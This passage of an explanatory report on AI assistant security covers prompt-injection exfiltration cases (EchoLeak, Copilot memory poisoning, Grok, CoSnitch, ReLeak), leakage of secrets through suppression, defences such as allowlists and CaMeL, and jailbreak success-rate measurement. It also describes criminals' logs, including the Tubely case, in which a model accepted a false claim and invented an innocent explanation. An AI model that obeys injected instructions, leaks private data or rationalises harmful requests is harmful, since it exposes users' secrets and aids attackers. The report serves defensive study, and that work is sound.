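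Readable text can also work better than an optimised string. Hofer and colleagues compared GCG with TAP, in which a language model writes readable injections and improves them using the target's responses. On the small open model Qwen3-4B, GCG succeeded 24.1% of the time and TAP 45.2%. Strings optimised on small open models didn't transfer to GPT-5. TAP, which could query GPT-5 directly, succeeded about 5% of the time.

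Hofer and colleagues attribute GCG's weaker results to its search being unstable when run with a reasonable amount of computing power, so a better search might narrow the gap. Their version of GCG kept the attacker's instruction readable and placed optimised tokens on both sides of it. An optimised string can therefore support a second instruction as well as a jailbreak.

An agent under such an attack can also still complete the user's task. *Learning to Inject* (2026) trained suffixes with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. When the attacker's goal stayed the same, agents completed users' tasks about as often as without an attack. They completed them less often when the attacker reused suffixes across different tasks and goals.

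The gibberish filters mentioned earlier can use a measure called perplexity. For a text of $n$ tokens $x_1, \ldots, x_n$,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\ldots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

If the model gives every token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Suppose a document has 980 tokens like this and a 20-token string whose tokens each have a probability of 1 in 5,000. The string's perplexity is 5,000, but the perplexity of the whole document rises only from 20 to about 22. To catch the string, a filter therefore has to examine short stretches of text, but it may then also flag harmless material such as product codes and unusual names.

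## How does private state get out, and what closes the route?

Most documented leaks from AI assistants needed three things: private data within the assistant's reach, text from an attacker, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of them prevents this kind of leak. Vendors have mostly tried to block the ways out, but researchers keep finding new ones. Experiments have also found that ordinary answers can carry traces of a secret without stating it, so the surest protection is to keep the secret away from the model.

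### What can leak, and where it can go

The code word "heron" is in the system prompt, but an assistant may have access to much more. The conversation contains whatever the user has typed, which may include passwords. Memory contains facts from earlier conversations. A workplace assistant can also search emails, calendars, chats and files, and an agent that uses other services may hold the credentials for them.

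Text can leave by four main channels.

| Channel | How "heron" would leave | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Visible reply | The assistant writes the word in its answer | Anyone who reads the answer |
| Link or image address | The assistant puts the word in a web address, and a person or program opens it | The owner of the server at that address |
| Tool call | The assistant sends an email or publishes a file that contains the word | The recipient, or the public |
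| Memory entry | The assistant stores a rule that makes it give the word away later | Whoever the later channel reaches |

Image addresses can carry private text out because a browser requests each image from a server, and the request includes the full address. If the address contains "heron", the server's owner can read the word in the request, even if the image doesn't exist. Many chat programs load images automatically, so the user doesn't have to click anything. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, a security researcher's account of flaws in Microsoft's Copilot assistants, traces these leaks to reports about Bing Chat in 2023. Microsoft was the first vendor to respond, and the makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini later fixed similar flaws.

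The software around the model can also leak private data by acting on the model's visible reply. Chang and colleagues describe an attack in which a user was reading a spreadsheet with a command-line assistant. When the user asked about one customer, an instruction in the spreadsheet made the model put data from other rows into its reply as a special code. The model only wrote text, but the Mac program that displayed the reply acted on the code and sent the data out in a network request.

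An agent can also let an attacker collect the data directly. In another of their cases, the attack used two web pages against Devin, a coding agent. One made it start a web server that exposed its files, and the other made it open that server to the internet and leak the address.

### Three conditions for a leak

The software developer Simon Willison calls the dangerous combination of private data, untrusted content and external communication the "lethal trifecta". If the company never gives "heron" to the assistant, an attacker can't get the word from it. If the assistant reads only text from people the company trusts, a stranger can't give it instructions. If it has no tools and its answers appear only as plain text on the user's screen, it can't send the word to a stranger.

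The same reasoning offers less protection when the user is the attacker. The user's message is then the untrusted text, and the secret can get out through the visible reply. A chat assistant needs both the message and the reply, so the company can reliably break the combination only by removing the secret.

Workplace assistants meet two of the conditions by design, since their job is to read private material, much of which comes from other people. Embrace The Red therefore argues that vendors can realistically control only external communication. This argument is persuasive for an assistant that has to search a whole inbox, but for narrower jobs a company can also limit which private data the agent can reach.

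### Leaks from Copilot, GitHub and Grok

Security researchers demonstrated all five of the leaks below.

| Case | What the assistant read | What it could give away | How the data left | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | An email | Any data in Copilot's context | Through Markdown, a formatting code that can create links and images | Microsoft fixed it before publication in June 2025 |
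| GitHub issue | A problem report in a public project | Information from private projects | In a proposed change to the public project | Chang and colleagues mention none |
| Copilot memory poisoning | A document about Albert Einstein | Passwords and codes from later conversations | In the address of a file that a web preview loaded | Memory: December 2025; preview: March 2026 |
| Grok | A web page | The user's name, rough location, subscription tier and prompts | In a web address that Grok opened | No public confirmation by late August 2026 |
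| CoSnitch, Copilot | An instruction inside a link | Emails, calendar entries and cloud files | In a web address that Copilot fetched | Microsoft fixed it on 18 August 2026 |

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) became known as the first "zero-click" attack on an AI assistant, one that didn't require the victim to click on anything. Aim Security found it in January 2025, reported it to Microsoft and, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), waited for a fix before publishing the details. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that one email was enough to take any data from the assistant's context. Microsoft said it had fixed the flaw on its own servers, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot targeted in first "zero-click" attack on an AI agent*.

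Adir Gruss, a cofounder of Aim Security, told Fortune (2025) that his team spent about three months working out how Copilot worked. The team considered EchoLeak a sign of a basic design flaw in AI agents, similar to the software weaknesses that let attackers take over computers in the 1990s. The later cases support this view because they involve different products and different routes for private state to get out.

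In the GitHub case, the agent published the private information in a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project's code. Blocking unfamiliar addresses wouldn't have helped, because the data went to GitHub, where the user had asked the agent to work. Reading private projects and proposing public changes are both normal uses of GitHub, but allowing both was dangerous in a task that began with a stranger's text.

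The memory attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, CVE-2026-24299, began with a document that planted a rule in the assistant's memory. When the user later typed a password or code into any conversation, the rule made Copilot create a small web page that loaded a file from the attacker's server, with the secret in the file's address. The only sign of the rule was a small "Memory updated" notice.

Embrace The Red lists Microsoft's fix for the memory flaw as 6 December 2025 and its fix for the preview flaw as 5 March 2026, nearly five months after the first report. The preview flaw was dangerous even without the memory flaw, because an attacker could use it through a shared Word document to take an email directly. Copilot's memory was on by default, and in April 2026 Microsoft's documentation still said that changes to it left no entries in the audit log, so a company would have had difficulty checking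 whether anyone had planted a rule.

In the Grok case, researchers at Adversa AI prepared a web page and asked Grok to summarise it. Gridinsoft's *Grok Cryptographic Context Injection Could Leak Chat History* stresses that this was a controlled demonstration and not a known breach, and that the prompts came from the current conversation. Adversa reported the problem to xAI, Grok's developer, on 3 June 2026 and could still reproduce it on 19 August. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) says Grok was still leaking data when the article appeared.

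xAI had rejected a similar report before. Embrace The Red's *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok* describes a malicious image that made Grok send chat messages to an outside server. The leak worked at the first attempt with three volunteers, but xAI closed the report and said the flaw had no practical impact.

Ars Technica also mentions a leak reported earlier that week, in which Copilot revealed a password from a user's inbox. The details match CoSnitch (CVE-2026-24301), which the security company Varonis reported to Microsoft in December 2025. But Ars Technica says the leak involved the enterprise version of Microsoft 365 Copilot, while the United Nations University (UNU) says CoSnitch affected only the personal version.

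The CoSnitch attack began with a link that opened Copilot in the victim's account and ran an instruction it contained. Notebookcheck explains that Copilot then searched the connected services, packed the results into a web address and fetched it. Passwords were among the data at risk, according to Expert Insights' *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Chain Lets Hackers Steal Data on a Single Link Click*. In another version of the attack, Copilot correctly summarized a web page while storing the attacker's rule in its memory. Changing the password didn't remove the rule, and UNU says users had to review and reset Copilot's memory themselves.

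### New routes after each fix

Researchers found several other leaks in Copilot between EchoLeak and the end of 2026. In January 2026, Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* reported that one click could expose a user's name, location and details from past chats, and that the attack kept running after the user closed the chat. The Next Web describes SearchLeak, a flaw in the enterprise version that Microsoft catalogued in June 2026. The attack began with a link to a genuine microsoft.com address, so tools that look for suspicious links were unlikely to flag it.

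In December 2026, Cato AI Labs published ReLeak, a set of three attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, as a sequel to EchoLeak (Simonovich, 2026, *ReLeak*). As in EchoLeak, the attacker sends an email that the victim doesn't need to open. Copilot retrieves it while handling an ordinary request, then sends data out through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code that it runs. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) dates the fixes to 17 September, 11 November and 15 November. Cato knew of no real attacks that had used these flaws.

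The ReLeak findings include a failure in Copilot's sandbox, the isolated environment where it runs code. Microsoft had documented that the sandbox blocked outgoing traffic, but the block failed. A company that relies on such a block needs to test it by running code inside the sandbox that tries to send data out.

These cases show that after one route is fixed, an attacker can look for another as long as the assistant still reads private data and untrusted text together. They don't show how often criminals use such attacks, or that Copilot is less secure than its rivals, since a widely used product attracts more researchers.

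### Secrets that leak through ordinary answers

A secret can also leak when nobody injects an instruction and the model never writes the secret. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) studies this as a game in which a challenger holds a private context and an attacker tries to learn one yes-or-no fact about it, such as whether the code word is a bird's name.

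1. The challenger picks a model $M$ and a private context $c$.
2. The attacker sends $k$ permitted prompts, one at a time, and reads the replies.
3. The attacker guesses $b'$, which is 1 for yes or 0 for no, and wins if $b' = \phi(c)$, where $\phi(c)$ is the true answer.

The attacker prepares by practising on the same model, which anyone can use. In practice conversations, the attacker chooses the secret and so can learn how replies differ from one secret to another. In the real game, the best guess is the answer that makes the observed replies most likely:

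$$b' = \arg\max_{b \in \{0,1\}} \prod_{i=1}^{k} P(r_i \mid p_i, b)$$

Here $p_i$ is a prompt, $r_i$ is the reply to it, and $P(r_i \mid p_i, b)$ is the probability of that reply if the answer is $b$. The attacker needs only the text that any customer would see.

Fairoze and colleagues gave eight commercial models a random number and told them never to reveal it. All eight refused to reveal it across 160 direct requests. The researchers then asked for harmless things, such as a list of numbers with the same number of digits. They tried to guess the secret from the replies with several methods, including small language models trained for the purpose. The table shows the best results.

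| Length of secret | Best result | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 digits | Whole number every time, on Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1% |
| 4 digits | Whole number 82% of the time on Claude Opus 4.6 and 44% on Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.01% |
| 8 digits | 41% of the individual digits, on Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10% |

When the private number had four or more digits, guesses based on replies from GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast were no better than chance. The table overstates the risk in a typical conversation because it uses the best combination of prompt and guessing method. Replies to requests for numbers of the right length leaked the most, and replies to open-ended requests leaked almost nothing.

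The researchers' explanation is that a model avoids writing a number it has to protect, so the number's absence reveals it. Suppose a model picks evenly from the numbers 00 to 99 but always leaves out the secret. Each of the other 99 numbers has a chance of $(98/99)^{1000}$, or about 1 in 26,000, of being absent from a list of 1,000, so the secret will almost certainly be the only number missing. Real models write some numbers more often than others, so an attacker first has to learn how often a model normally writes each one.

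Fairoze and colleagues measure this avoidance, which they call suppression, as

$$1 - \frac{P(\text{secret})}{10^{-N}}$$

where $P(\text{secret})$ is the share of the model's $N$-digit numbers that match the secret, and $10^{-N}$ is the share expected by chance. If a two-digit secret makes up 0.2% of the numbers instead of 1%, suppression is 0.8.

Several results support this explanation. When the context contained other numbers of the same length, the attacker could recover only the protected one. Across the eight models, those that suppressed more also leaked more (rank correlation 0.95), though the correlation mostly reflects the gap between models that leaked and models that didn't.

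Varying the wording of the secrecy order tests this more directly. With a short order, guesses about Claude Opus 4.6's secret were right for 5.4% of digits, below the 10% expected by chance. With a long, emphatic policy, they were right for 64.3%. GPT-5.4 behaved similarly, while Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked strongly whatever the wording. A company that responds to a leak by making its secrecy order more forceful could make this kind of leak worse.

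The researchers also looked for traces of personal memories in Claude Opus 4.6's answers to everyday tasks. They gave the model random selections from 15 facts about one invented user, such as health conditions and financial events, and trained a classifier to tell from the answers which facts were in the context. The classifier detected 63.8% of the facts that were present and wrongly reported about 32% of those that were absent, which is well above chance but far from reliable for any one fact.

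A language model that looked for mentions of each fact recognised 8.2%, with a false alarm rate of 2.4%. At the same false alarm rate, the trained classifier recognised 14.0%. Checking only for open mentions therefore misses some of the influence that private facts have on replies.

In a final experiment, the researchers switched to prompt injection and tried to extract a nine-digit US Social Security number from a personal assistant. They recovered the whole number in 52 of 70 trials on Claude Opus 4.6 and 29 of 70 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, although neither model revealed it when asked directly. Claude wrote the number openly in 69 of its 70 trials, so a simple search of the output would have caught nearly all of them, but it would have caught none of Gemini's.

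It is unclear how much of this applies to "heron". The order to protect it names a specific value, which this kind of leak requires. But the number experiments assumed the attacker knew the secret's length, and Fairoze and colleagues didn't try to recover words. They suggest training models to write a protected number as often as any other. This is feasible for a short number, but nobody can list every phrase that might hint at a secret word.

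### Blocking unapproved addresses

The most direct way to close the link and image channel is to let the assistant's software load only addresses on an approved list. The software enforces this rule whatever the model writes, so it still works after an injection has succeeded. The rule does not help if an attacker can receive data at an approved domain. Embrace The Red found that Copilot's lists differed between the applications that included it and were often too broad, with some domains controlled by Microsoft's customers.

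Google and OpenAI use a different test, in which the assistant opens an address on its own only if a search engine has already indexed it as a public page. An address created during an attack to carry someone's password would fail this test. Embrace The Red recommends this approach but says that attackers can still get small amounts of data past it. The test also restricts legitimate use, since a new page or a private link may not be in the search index.

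Neither version closes the other channels. The GitHub leak went to an approved site, and an attacker who reads the assistant's replies directly doesn't need an outside address.

### Asking before sending

For emails, posts and other tool calls, the software can show the user what the agent is about to send and wait for approval. In the earlier example of a report going to both a supervisor and an attacker, the user could notice the extra recipient. The approval message needs to show the recipients and the full content, because one that only asks whether to send the report would hide the problem, since the user did ask for that.

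The software, not the model, must also ask the question. In the Copilot memory attack, the user only answered a planted question about the summary and never approved a change to memory. Embrace The Red suggests that assistants save a memory automatically only when the user's own message clearly asks for it, and otherwise propose it first.

Frequent confirmation requests make an agent less useful, and people may start approving them without reading. Confirmation therefore works better for rare actions with serious effects than for routine ones.

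### Separating privileges

A company can also avoid giving the same agent private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out. An agent that handles public problem reports could have access to one public project and no private ones. In the GitHub case, the agent would then have had nothing private to publish when it followed the injected instruction. But it also couldn't look up a related fix in the company's private code, so someone would have to give it that code or do that part of the job separately.

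The assistant needs even less access to the code word. If staff use "heron" to identify themselves, a small program can compare what they type with the stored word and return only "yes" or "no". The assistant can call this program without having the word in its context, so a game, a second instruction or a long list of harmless questions can't extract it from there. The program still has to limit the number of guesses.

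Keeping a secret out of the model's context is also the clearest protection against inadvertent leaks. Fairoze and colleagues argue that a model's output can carry information about a secret as long as the secret is in its context. For data that the assistant must use, such as emails it has to summarise, separation can only reduce how much of the data each context contains.

### Tracking where data came from

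Some agents need private data, outside text and tools for the same task. Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data and uses the labels to decide where it may go. One kind of label lists who may read the data. When the agent combines two pieces, only people allowed to read both may read the result:

$$\text{readers}(x, y) = \text{readers}(x) \cap \text{readers}(y)$$

Suppose only the user and a supervisor may read a report, while anyone may read a web page. Only the user and the supervisor may then read a summary of both. If an instruction on the page makes the agent try to email the summary to a stranger, the software blocks the email without having to identify the instruction as an attack.

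Another kind of label records whether data came from a trusted source. The software can then prevent a web page's content from determining the recipient of an email, even when it allows the agent to quote the page in the message.

CaMeL combines this kind of tracking with a design that divides the work between two language models. One model plans the task from the user's request without reading any untrusted material. The other reads that material and extracts the required information, but can't use tools. Ordinary software carries out the plan and checks each tool call against security rules. Text on a web page can't add a step to the plan because the planning model never sees it.

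Chang and colleagues tested CaMeL on the 40 attack variants described earlier. It cut successful attacks from seven to one (17.5% to 2.5%), but the agent with CaMeL completed only 27.5% of the users' tasks. On the 40 original attacks, the same model without a defence had completed every task.

That is a serious drawback, but the comparison is rough because the variants sometimes changed the user's task too. The drop in attacks also rests on only six cases, and an agent that finishes fewer tasks has fewer chances to carry out a harmful instruction. The test was hard for CaMeL because it mainly restricts actions, and these attacks tried to change the content of an expected action. The figures may therefore be a poor guide to its performance on other attacks and tasks.

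When a secret such as "heron" is in the system prompt, every reply the model writes could depend on it, so a strict tracking system would have to treat every reply as secret and show the user nothing. A looser system would block only replies that contained the word, but the experiments on inadvertent leaks show that this can miss replies that reveal information in other ways. Tracking works best when software keeps the secret apart from the model that writes the reply.

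### Wrong content and poisoned memories

A label records where information came from, but it can't show whether the information is true. In an example from Chang and colleagues, a user asks for a summary of a \$500 invoice, and an instruction in the invoice makes the agent report a total of \$50. The agent reads the right document, takes no extra action and sends the summary to the right person, so every flow of information is allowed.

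A change to a payment is more dangerous, because the money may go to the wrong account. A rule against taking account numbers from untrusted documents would stop this, but it would also stop the agent from paying an honest supplier whose account number appears only on the invoice. The software could instead compare the number with a list of known suppliers or ask the user to check it.

Trusted sources can cause harm too, as with the altered Skill described earlier. An employee may also put an instruction in an internal email, so approving a source shouldn't mean approving every instruction it contains.

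Memory can turn untrusted text into trusted text. If an assistant stores a rule from a stranger's document and later reads it back as the user's own preference, the rule has lost its original label. Chang and colleagues conclude that information-flow control needs separate controls on what enters memory and how the assistant uses it later. One such control would store each entry's source with it and apply the same restrictions in every later conversation. An audit log would let a company find and remove entries that came from a document it later finds to be malicious.

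## How often do these attacks succeed, and what do the tests miss?

Published success rates for these attacks range from zero to nearly 100%, but they aren't directly comparable because the tests differ in the attacker's goal, how they judge success, the number of attempts and whether the attacker adapts. In some of their developers' tests, recent models resist most single attempts, but attackers who keep trying succeed much more often. Several common benchmarks contain no scenario framing. Real attackers often need only a simple claim. In chat logs that criminals left exposed, many of them just told the model that they had permission.

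### What goes into a success rate

Suppose a tester attacks the assistant that guards "heron" 1,000 times. The success rate could be very different if success means making the assistant email the word to a stranger rather than write it in its reply. The email is probably harder to obtain, because the assistant has to use a tool as well as disclose the secret.

The judge's mistakes matter most when real successes are rare. If 10 of 1,000 attempts succeed, the true rate is 1%. A judge that recognises all 10 but also wrongly flags 2% of the 990 failures will count about 30 successes and report a rate of 3%.

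Now suppose the attempts cover 50 different secrets, with 20 attempts at each. The 10 successes are still 1% of attempts, but the attacker has obtained 20% of the secrets if each success reveals a different one, and only 2% if they all reveal the same one. A success rate therefore means little unless the tester explains whether it counts attempts or secrets.

Some testers use an adaptive attacker, who reads each reply and adjusts the next attempt, while others replay a fixed list of attacks. A fixed list may produce a low success rate only because the developer has already trained the model on similar attacks.

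### A 2% chance, repeated

An attack that works 2% of the time sounds weak, but over 100 independent tries it succeeds at least once about 87% of the time. The chance of failing every time is 0.98 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 13%. With a chance $p$ per try and $k$ independent tries, the chance of at least one success is

$$P_k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

| Tries at 2% each | Chance of at least one success |
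|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 35 | 51% |
| 100 | 87% |
| 200 | 98% |

Tries are independent if the result of one doesn't help predict the next. Real tries rarely are, because some goals are harder than others and rewordings of one attack tend to fail for the same reason. Suppose an attack succeeds 20% of the time on one goal in ten and never on the other nine. The average is still 2% per try, but after 100 tries at each goal, the attacker will almost certainly have reached that one goal and none of the others. The success rate is then 10%, rather than the 87% expected if every try were independent with a 2% chance of success.

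Differences in difficulty can only lower the result. If $p$ varies between goals but stays the same from try to try, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[1-(1-p)^k\right] \le 1-\left(1-\mathbb{E}[p]\right)^k$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all goals. The simple formula is therefore an upper limit for an attacker who learns nothing along the way. An adaptive attacker can exceed it, because a failure may show what to change. A defender can also cut the series short by detecting the attempts and closing the account.

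In Anthropic's February 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the chance of at least one successful attack rose much more slowly than it would have if repeated attempts were independent. VentureBeat reports that when the model operated software through a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a prompt injection succeeded on the first attempt 17.8% of the time. At that rate, eight independent attempts would have a 79% chance of at least one success, but the measured figure was 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Probably some of the attacker's goals were much harder than others, or many later attempts repeated the weaknesses of earlier ones.

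The single-attempt rate was far too low as an estimate of a persistent attacker's chance of success. Anthropic's safeguards lowered the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts to 57.1%, still more than three times the unprotected rate for one attempt.

The same model resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. If the attempts were independent, an attack with a 1.5% chance of success per attempt would still fail all 200 times about 5% of the time, so the test can't confidently rule out success rates below 1.5%. OpenAI similarly warns in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that seeing no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

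### Jailbreaks of recent models

The results below are for earlier Claude and GPT models, so they don't give success rates for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Google's Gemini 4. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November 2026. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, and Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. A tester therefore has to say whether they attacked the model alone or the product with its safeguards.

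OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, on a set of jailbreaks that sought forbidden help with cyberattacks. The model refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. This is one test of one subject, and the remaining 8.5% may not all be successful attacks, because some of the answers may have been useless and classifiers outside the model may block others. In a separate safety overview, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra also resists jailbreaks better over longer sequences of messages and actions.

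In the multi-turn tests in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model did better than Opus 5 in conversations about biological weapons, worse in those about surveillance and influence operations, and about the same in those about child safety and mental health. A single average could hide these differences and mislead a company concerned about surveillance.

Some jailbreak tests don't produce a success rate. Before Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, its staff worked with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private organisations to attack the model's safeguards for thousands of hours. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that none of them found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. This is useful evidence of how much effort a universal jailbreak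 takes, but it can't show how often a narrower attack works. Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak.

### Prompt injection in recent models

The route an attack takes can affect the result as much as the choice of model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when the attack came directly through the chat, but failed more often when it came through tools and outside content. The rules are clearest for such content, because vendors give it no authority. A company that builds an agent therefore learns little from a low failure rate in chat.

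For coding agents, Digital Applied's (2026) summary of Fable 5's system card gives a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on Fable 5, compared with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. The test allowed 200 attempts per scenario, and these rates could be per attempt or per scenario. If they are per attempt, 200 independent attempts would succeed at least once 56% of the time against Fable 5 and 99% of the time against Opus 4.8. If they are the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts worked, Fable 5 resisted every attempt in almost all scenarios. Either way, its rate was about a fifth of Opus 4.8's.

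The environments and attacks behind these numbers may have been quite different, so Opus 4.6's zero in a restricted coding environment doesn't mean it is safer than Fable 5. Comparisons are more reliable when one tester runs the same attacks on several models. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 had the best result of any model so far on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. But on Anthropic's own coding and computer-use safety tests, Mythos 5 scored between two of the company's earlier models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview.

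Without Anthropic's production safeguards, Opus 5.5 did at least as well as Opus 5 on every prompt injection test that the company reports. But resisting injected instructions is evidently a different skill from refusing a harmful user, because Anthropic also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. In the agent tests, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model that Anthropic evaluated, and it helped most often with harmless and dual-use security work.

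### Attacks that the benchmarks leave out

Damianakis and Psounis found no templates with scenario framing in four agent benchmarks: AgentDojo, InjecAgent, ASB and AgentDyn. These benchmarks therefore provide almost no evidence about context-framing attacks. An agent could resist every attack in them and still fail against one framed as a game, a story or a training exercise.

A large benchmark can have this problem as easily as a small one. Chang and colleagues applied their nine dimensions to nine benchmarks and found that most covered only a small part of the possible attacks. They looked at pairs of categories, such as an attack that is both hidden from the user and active only under a condition. Nine dimensions form 36 pairs, and each pair has four combinations of categories, so there are

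$$\binom{9}{2} \times 2^2 = 144$$

combinations in all. Even with the nine benchmarks pooled, 13% of these, or about 19, had no test. The gaps were mostly among the rarer categories.

If all the categories can occur together, six well-chosen cases can cover all 144 pairwise combinations. That would still be a very thin test, because each attack has nine properties, which give 512 full combinations. But the arithmetic supports Chang and colleagues' complaint that people mistake a benchmark's size for its coverage. A benchmark with thousands of samples may just repeat a handful of attack types.

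The absence of scenario framing from the benchmarks may be a less urgent gap for some agents than it seems. Scenario framing appeared in 14% of the curated attack templates that Damianakis and Psounis labelled, but the share was only 4% among adaptive attackers in LLMail-Inject, a contest in which people attacked an email assistant. These attackers could choose any method and see what worked. However, they favoured several other methods that the benchmarks neglect, so the contest results are no reason to trust the benchmarks more.

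The contest is weaker evidence about chat assistants, because someone who can only leave text in an email has no conversation in which to build up a frame. The 4% also measures how often people tried framing, not how often it worked.

About 2% of the distinct submissions to LLMail-Inject and the SaTML secret-extraction contest achieved their goal. This figure doesn't measure a competent attacker's chance of success, because it includes people's early experiments. A contestant who failed 49 times and then found a working attack would have a success rate of 2%. Damianakis and Psounis also removed exact duplicates, so a successful text that many contestants copied counts only once.

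### What real attackers type

Criminals' own records give a different kind of evidence from contests and benchmarks. In August 2026, Cisco's security research group, Talos, published an analysis of files that attackers had left behind while using AI tools. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the attackers had accidentally exposed the files online. The files included prompt histories from coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini.

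Talos found that most of the time the user simply claimed to have permission, and the model complied. It found no sophisticated encodings. Many users claimed to own the equipment they wanted to attack. Others described the work as a capture-the-flag exercise or a bug bounty, in which a company pays people for finding flaws. Some split a risky job across several sessions and files, or wrote blanket permissions into the files the assistant reads before it starts work. One group avoided refusals by describing harmful steps with neutral verbs.

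Several of these are context-framing attacks in their simplest form. A capture-the-flag label presents a break-in as an exercise, and a standing permission is a special policy. None of them needs the invented rules or payoffs that researchers have studied. A test suite with only elaborate games would miss the most common approach in these logs.

One user asked for help building a tool to test a home network's defences against floods of traffic. The model asked some questions, accepted the explanation and wrote the software. The user then turned to the real purpose, which involved a network of nearly 2,000 Android televisions. The model began to object, and kept objecting while the user insisted the devices were virtual machines.

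By then the model had delivered the basic tool. A test that scored only the final turn would record a refusal and count the attack as failed. Tests of gradual attacks on coding agents therefore need a judge that looks at everything the model has produced, including files from earlier in the session.

In a second case, a single unsupported claim changed a model's assessment. An operator wanted to send mass emails that looked like account updates from a website called Tubely. The model first objected that people in one of the address lists had never signed up for the site, and called the plan close to phishing. The operator then claimed that the addresses belonged to former Tubely users. The model accepted this, wrote that the ethical question had disappeared, and invented an innocent explanation for the names of the lists. The files contradicted that explanation.

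The logs show that simple claims often worked on several models and platforms, but they can't be used to estimate a success rate. They come from people careless enough to expose them, and more cautious attackers may use other methods. Someone who met a firm refusal could also switch models, as one user did by moving to an uncensored version.

Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found over 12,000 injections aimed at other people's assistants, or about one per 100,000 addresses. They also cite a Google measurement that malicious injections on the web rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. These figures measure how common planted instructions are, but assistants may ignore most of them.

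### Whether a successful answer is useful

Harm is easiest to judge when an attack tries to steal a secret, because the tester knows the real code word, such as "heron", and can check whether the reply reveals it. Jailbreaks that produce instructions are much harder to judge, because a confident answer can be wrong in ways that only an expert would notice. When stricter judges scored the gradual attack called Foot-In-The-Door, for example, most of its apparent successes no longer counted.

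An attacker can find out whether software works by running it. The tools in the Cisco Talos logs often worked badly. The Tubely emails failed a standard authentication check throughout the recorded period, so Gmail began to limit them. Another operator used AI to build a system that broke into web servers through a known flaw and collected passwords and keys. Talos found that this system had mislabelled vulnerabilities, duplicated code and features that didn't work as intended.

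That second system nevertheless collected thousands of files, including 3,048 source files in one folder. A judge might have scored the model's code poorly for quality, but it still did damage. Users can also ask the model to fix each fault they find, as the mail operator constantly did. Talos concludes that the user's skill largely determines the outcome. Novices got limited tools that they couldn't improve, while skilled operators built highly effective ones.

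People also make the opposite mistake of claiming a jailbreak when the output contains nothing dangerous. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic examined examples from a researcher who claimed to have broken Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic concluded that some of the outputs didn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. The company had an interest in this conclusion, but the case shows that any judge needs to check whether the target model wrote the text and whether the text gives the attacker anything new.

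### The order that took Fable 5 offline

Disagreement over what counts as a serious jailbreak led to the shutdown of two models in June 2026. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered it to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

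Anthropic believed that a reported jailbreak had prompted the order. The government's letter gave a broader reason. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story. The two explanations are compatible, since a way around the safeguards would make the models more useful to such users.

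Researchers at Amazon found the jailbreak. Anthropic first described it as little more than asking the model to read a particular set of code and fix any flaws. This resembles a frame that makes the harmful step part of an honest job, because fixing a flaw requires finding it. Fable 5 identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

The attack got past a safeguard, so a simple test would count it as a success. To find out how much it helped the attacker, Anthropic tried the same tasks on weaker models. Many of them also found the flaws, including GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic therefore considered the jailbreak minor. It had set its safeguards to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin, and in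 its view the attack had unlocked only requests within that margin.

Anthropic's comparison is the right kind of test, because a forbidden answer adds little danger if anyone can get it from another model without an attack. But Anthropic was defending its own product, so the comparison would be more convincing if an outside evaluator had repeated it and published the results.

The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). He added that his department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

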